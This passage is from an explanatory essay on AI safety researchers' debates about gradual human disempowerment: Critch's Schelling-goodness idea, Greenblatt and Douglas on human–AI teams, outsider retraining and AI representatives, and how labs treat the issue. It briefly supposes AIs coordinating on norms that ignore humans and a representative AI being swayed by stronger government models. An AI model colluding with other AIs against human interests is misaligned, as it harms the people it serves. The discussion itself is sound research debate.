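Christiano had used similar words in a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, more than a year before the disempowerment paper. When the host asked what a good world after AGI would look like, he said that he often had in mind a likely outcome and not only the best one. In the future he considered typical, groups of people still competed economically and militarily, but AIs increasingly did the competing for them, and people owned shares in companies that AIs ran. Duvenaud doubts that an arrangement close to this one would protect anyone for long. Christiano may have changed his mind by 2026,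 so the interview is a poor substitute for the talk.

Before the workshop, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published an essay on the subject of his Berkeley talk. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) starts with an example in the style of the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris the next day, but the phone network fails before they settle on a time or place. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to make the most obvious choice.

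Critch applies this reasoning to moral questions. He asks how a population would answer if its members had to call an action either good or bad, could hardly communicate, and all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. If they would answer "good", the action is Schelling-good for that population. In the broadest version, the population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Its members share no history, so they must rely on very general considerations, such as which norms help civilisations survive and grow. Critch stresses that "Schelling-good" describes how a population would answer and doesn't mean that the action is good.

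The answer becomes easier to predict as the population grows. Suppose each member independently has a 60% chance of saying that lying is bad. In a population of 11, a majority will say so about 75% of the time, and in a population of 101, about 98%. Members who realise this will be more confident of guessing the common answer, so more will take part, which makes agreement even more likely. Critch suggests that AIs could use this effect to settle on norms when privacy or distance prevents them from negotiating every detail.

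People might benefit if AIs agreed on norms that also protected humans, but the same arithmetic would turn a 60% leaning towards ignoring humans into near-certain agreement to ignore them. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay suggested that members of a civilisation that robs outsiders might accept that "stealing is bad" is the common answer, but find the question unnatural. If asked separately about insiders and outsiders, they might agree that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. The result therefore depends on who frames the question, and people who have nothing to offer AIs could easily be the outsiders.

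### Is it worth making people more useful?

The most detailed argument about priorities took place in the comments on Douglas's project list. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned the proposal to build AI that works with people, because he expected machines to automate everything soon afterwards. At best, he thought, full automation would arrive a little later or people would be somewhat more productive until it did, and he asked why either would help much.

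Douglas's main answer was that there may be a crucial period in which AIs are better than people, but people and AIs together are better still. Chess went through a similar period. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers of their own. Today's chess programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. Douglas wanted to lengthen this period by making human–AI teams effective sooner and keeping people useful for longer.

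Douglas was less sure of his other reasons. Companies may be building fully autonomous agents because these are an obvious target, and good alternatives might draw away some of the investment. More cooperation would also produce more records of healthy interaction between people and AIs, which could help developers make later systems friendlier. Tests of whether a model is emotionally healthy for its users would give companies something to improve. Douglas thought companies didn't care enough to create such tests themselves but would take easy steps to do well on them.

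Greenblatt replied that the best way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which also brings full automation closer. If human–AI teams would otherwise outperform AI alone from 2027 to 2030, tools that made this period start six months earlier and end six months later would extend it from three years to four. But if the tools attracted so much investment that full automation came in 2028, the period would shrink to a year and a half. Greenblatt also thought that the pressures Douglas described would apply to productive human–AI teams if AI companies kept most of the control.

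Douglas conceded that his proposal would make the problem worse in some ways, but guessed that any solution would need it. He could imagine Greenblatt being right about investment. He suspected that they still disagreed because of deeper assumptions, since he put more weight than Greenblatt on AI's effects on society and thought it easier to influence what kind of AGI people build. Neither offered data, but economists could collect some by checking whether companies that build tools for human–AI teams later spend more or less on autonomous agents.

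Greenblatt said that he couldn't form a picture of gradual disempowerment that both made sense to him and matched the paper's claims, and that he might be missing something. This is more awkward for the programmes than a firm objection, because Greenblatt was interested enough to write several long comments. If he couldn't work out what the problem was, other alignment researchers may have given up sooner.

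### Greenblatt's own list

He also described what he would do if he shared the worry, in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which took him about an hour and a half. The intelligence curse is Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's name for a closely related danger, in which powerful institutions lose their reason to invest in people whose work they no longer need.

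Greenblatt's most original proposal would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. The companies would keep selling access, but other firms could compete to offer versions that serve their users more faithfully. Independent inspectors would check that outsiders really had this access, or secure third parties would hold the models and provide it themselves. Some countries similarly require telecoms companies that own cables to let competitors use them. Greenblatt hoped this would spread power almost as widely as publishing the models would, while still allowing restrictions on uses such as making biological weapons.

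Greenblatt also wanted everyone to have an AI representative early enough for it to make a difference. It would invest its user's money as well as anyone else's AI could, and warn the user if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of the government. He thought this would mostly solve the problem. Finally, he suggested making the public more aware of what AI can do, so that people negotiate while they still have power.

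Greenblatt ranked the other work on Douglas's list lower. He favoured redistribution and keeping democracy, but thought there was less to gain from working on them now. He would leave the theory of how societies and their members shape one another to future AI advisers. Douglas's best guess was also that people will have to wait for early, aligned AGI to work out this theory, though he saw no harm in starting now. One of the people behind the intelligence curse was less willing to wait, and doubted that an AI trained to improve measurable results would do real work on such questions.

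Commenters mostly criticised the idea of giving individuals AI representatives. One asked what a labourer's AI could do for him after robots had taken his job, since he would have nothing to bargain with. Another imagined being represented by GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much better model, and expected his representative to end up believing whatever the government wanted. On 4 June 2025, Kulveit published a reply titled "Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment". Greenblatt had written that the representatives should be competitive with other AIs, but somebody would have to pay for that, and governments and large companies can always buy more copies.

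The retraining proposal was better received. The same intelligence curse author called it a great idea and said he wasn't sure he had heard it before. It came out of an hour and a half of work by a sceptic, and the field's own advocates had apparently missed it. GideonF's draft on permanent disempowerment, published that July, linked to Greenblatt's post.

Greenblatt ended the post by saying that he wasn't particularly recommending these projects, given his views about the most important risks. He considers misaligned AI a bigger danger and doubts that gradual disempowerment would leave every human without power. He wrote the post as a courtesy, offering the kind of help he would want from someone with the opposite priorities. He said he would generally not answer comments because the subject could easily take up a lot of his time.

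### Would people see it coming?

Forethought's staff disagreed about how much effort to spend on gradual disempowerment. When the group launched in 2025, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether it would consider plans for avoiding the problem. A team member replied that it would, and that Douglas had already spoken at one of its seminars. The team member was personally less convinced of the value of this work.

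The team member thought people would probably foresee the bad outcomes and prevent them, especially with good advice from AI. They also thought that some of the likelier outcomes might be strange rather than bad, and that it seemed particularly hard to steer history away from the ones that were bad. According to the same reply, Fin Moorhouse and Tom Davidson were much more worried, although Davidson has also criticised the economic part of the argument.

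Another commenter answered that many AI safety researchers had already failed to see such problems coming, for example by trusting companies to put safety ahead of competition. The commenter added that foresight might not be enough, because fishermen can all see that a lake is running out of fish and each still gains by catching one more. The commenter also compared the team member's reasoning to assuming that somebody else will deal with any real problem.

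The claims that people will prevent disempowerment and that it is hard to prevent are compatible if they apply to different cases. Society might handle the easy cases without help from specialists, and nobody might be able to solve the hardest. More research would change the result only in the cases between these, where people succeed if somebody has prepared a solution in advance. Nobody in the exchange estimated how common such cases are. The participants largely agreed that steering would be difficult, but the commenter saw that as a reason to do more work.

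The team member thought the most important practical consequence was that anyone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously should be more in favour of a single international project to build AGI. Such a project would reduce competition between companies and countries, but it might also make a coup easier, as might Douglas's single national laboratory.

### Dividing a small number of researchers

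Duvenaud supports work on both problems. He considers aligning a civilisation more neglected and much harder, but he told Wiblin that research on sudden loss of control is still "massively underinvested in".

These views can support working on either problem. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 40 on society-level problems, and each doubling of a group does as much good as its previous doubling. One more person then brings the smaller group 25 times as far towards its next doubling, so a newcomer should join it unless doubling the alignment workforce would do more than 25 times as much good as doubling the smaller group. If the two problems are equally important, alignment is the better choice if society-level research is thirty times harder, but not if it is only ten times harder. Duvenaud did not say how much harder he thinks society-level research is, and there are few finished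 projects from which to estimate it.

The two camps at the San Diego workshop, which Douglas called "strange bedfellows", disagreed about how hard alignment is but had a reason to work together. Both want more people to notice that there is no plan for organising society around obedient AIs. The optimists expect to have such AIs, so they need a plan. The pessimists can cite the lack of one to argue for halting AGI without having to convince anyone that AIs will turn against their makers.

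A convincing plan might separate the optimists from the pessimists, because it would give the optimists what they wanted and take away one of the pessimists' arguments. But the two groups could share some tools, as a discussion under Greenblatt's post suggests. One reader asked why neither he nor the original essays had seriously considered banning certain forms of AI. Another answered that the main difficulty is giving countries a reason to agree to a ban, rather than enforcing it, and that AI might help people reach such an agreement. Better negotiation tools could therefore be useful for stopping AGI as well as for living with it.

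### Speakers, co-authors and the laboratories

Attendance at the workshops is weak evidence of how researchers spend the rest of the year, since a speaker can prepare a six-minute talk in a few days. By December 2025 Carlsmith had joined Anthropic, and he gave a talk that month on how human-like an aligned AI should be. The San Diego workshop was by invitation, while FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a more conventional alignment meeting held just before the same NeurIPS conference, drew over 300 researchers.

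Co-authoring a paper is somewhat better evidence of a change in priorities than giving a talk, because it takes longer. But most people on a long author list, like the one for full-stack alignment, may have spent little time on the paper. Duvenaud and Douglas were extending their own work when they supervised the study of Claude conversations, so their involvement doesn't show that other researchers' priorities changed. Second or third papers by alignment researchers with no earlier connection to the subject would be clearer evidence.

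David Dalrymple, who was on the Berkeley programme, is the clearest case of a researcher changing direction. He had led a British government programme on using mathematical proof to make AI safe. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (July 2026) described his move to a new agenda, though he still considers proofs essential. He no longer thinks global coordination on the safe use of AI is plausible, so he asks whether aligned AIs can recognise shared notions of good and form coalitions to defend them. This is close to Critch's subject and to Millidge's hope that friendly AIs will band together. It is unclear whether the workshops influenced him. His pessimism about coordination conflicts with Carlsmith's optimism and with any plan for a negotiated pause.

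The leading laboratories have shown interest in AI's effects on society without adopting the programmes. In 2025 Google DeepMind divided the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but its technical plan covered only the first two. In a talk that OpenAI published in February 2026, its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, described his move away from purely technical safety. He had come to think that what counts as safe depends partly on negotiation with society, and that the whole social system around an AI has to produce acceptable outcomes for everyone in it. Proponents of full-stack alignment would agree, but one employee's views aren't evidence that OpenAI has moved researchers or computing power to the problem.

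Google DeepMind also invited the economist Tyler Cowen to speak in July 2026. His talk, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), asked what people's lives would be like and where they would find meaning, a different question from whether they would still have any say. Anthropic has gone further, with the Claude study and the Anthropic Institute's work on jobs and the rule of law. But none of the three companies appears to have published a 2026 research agenda that makes gradual disempowerment a priority alongside misuse and misalignment.
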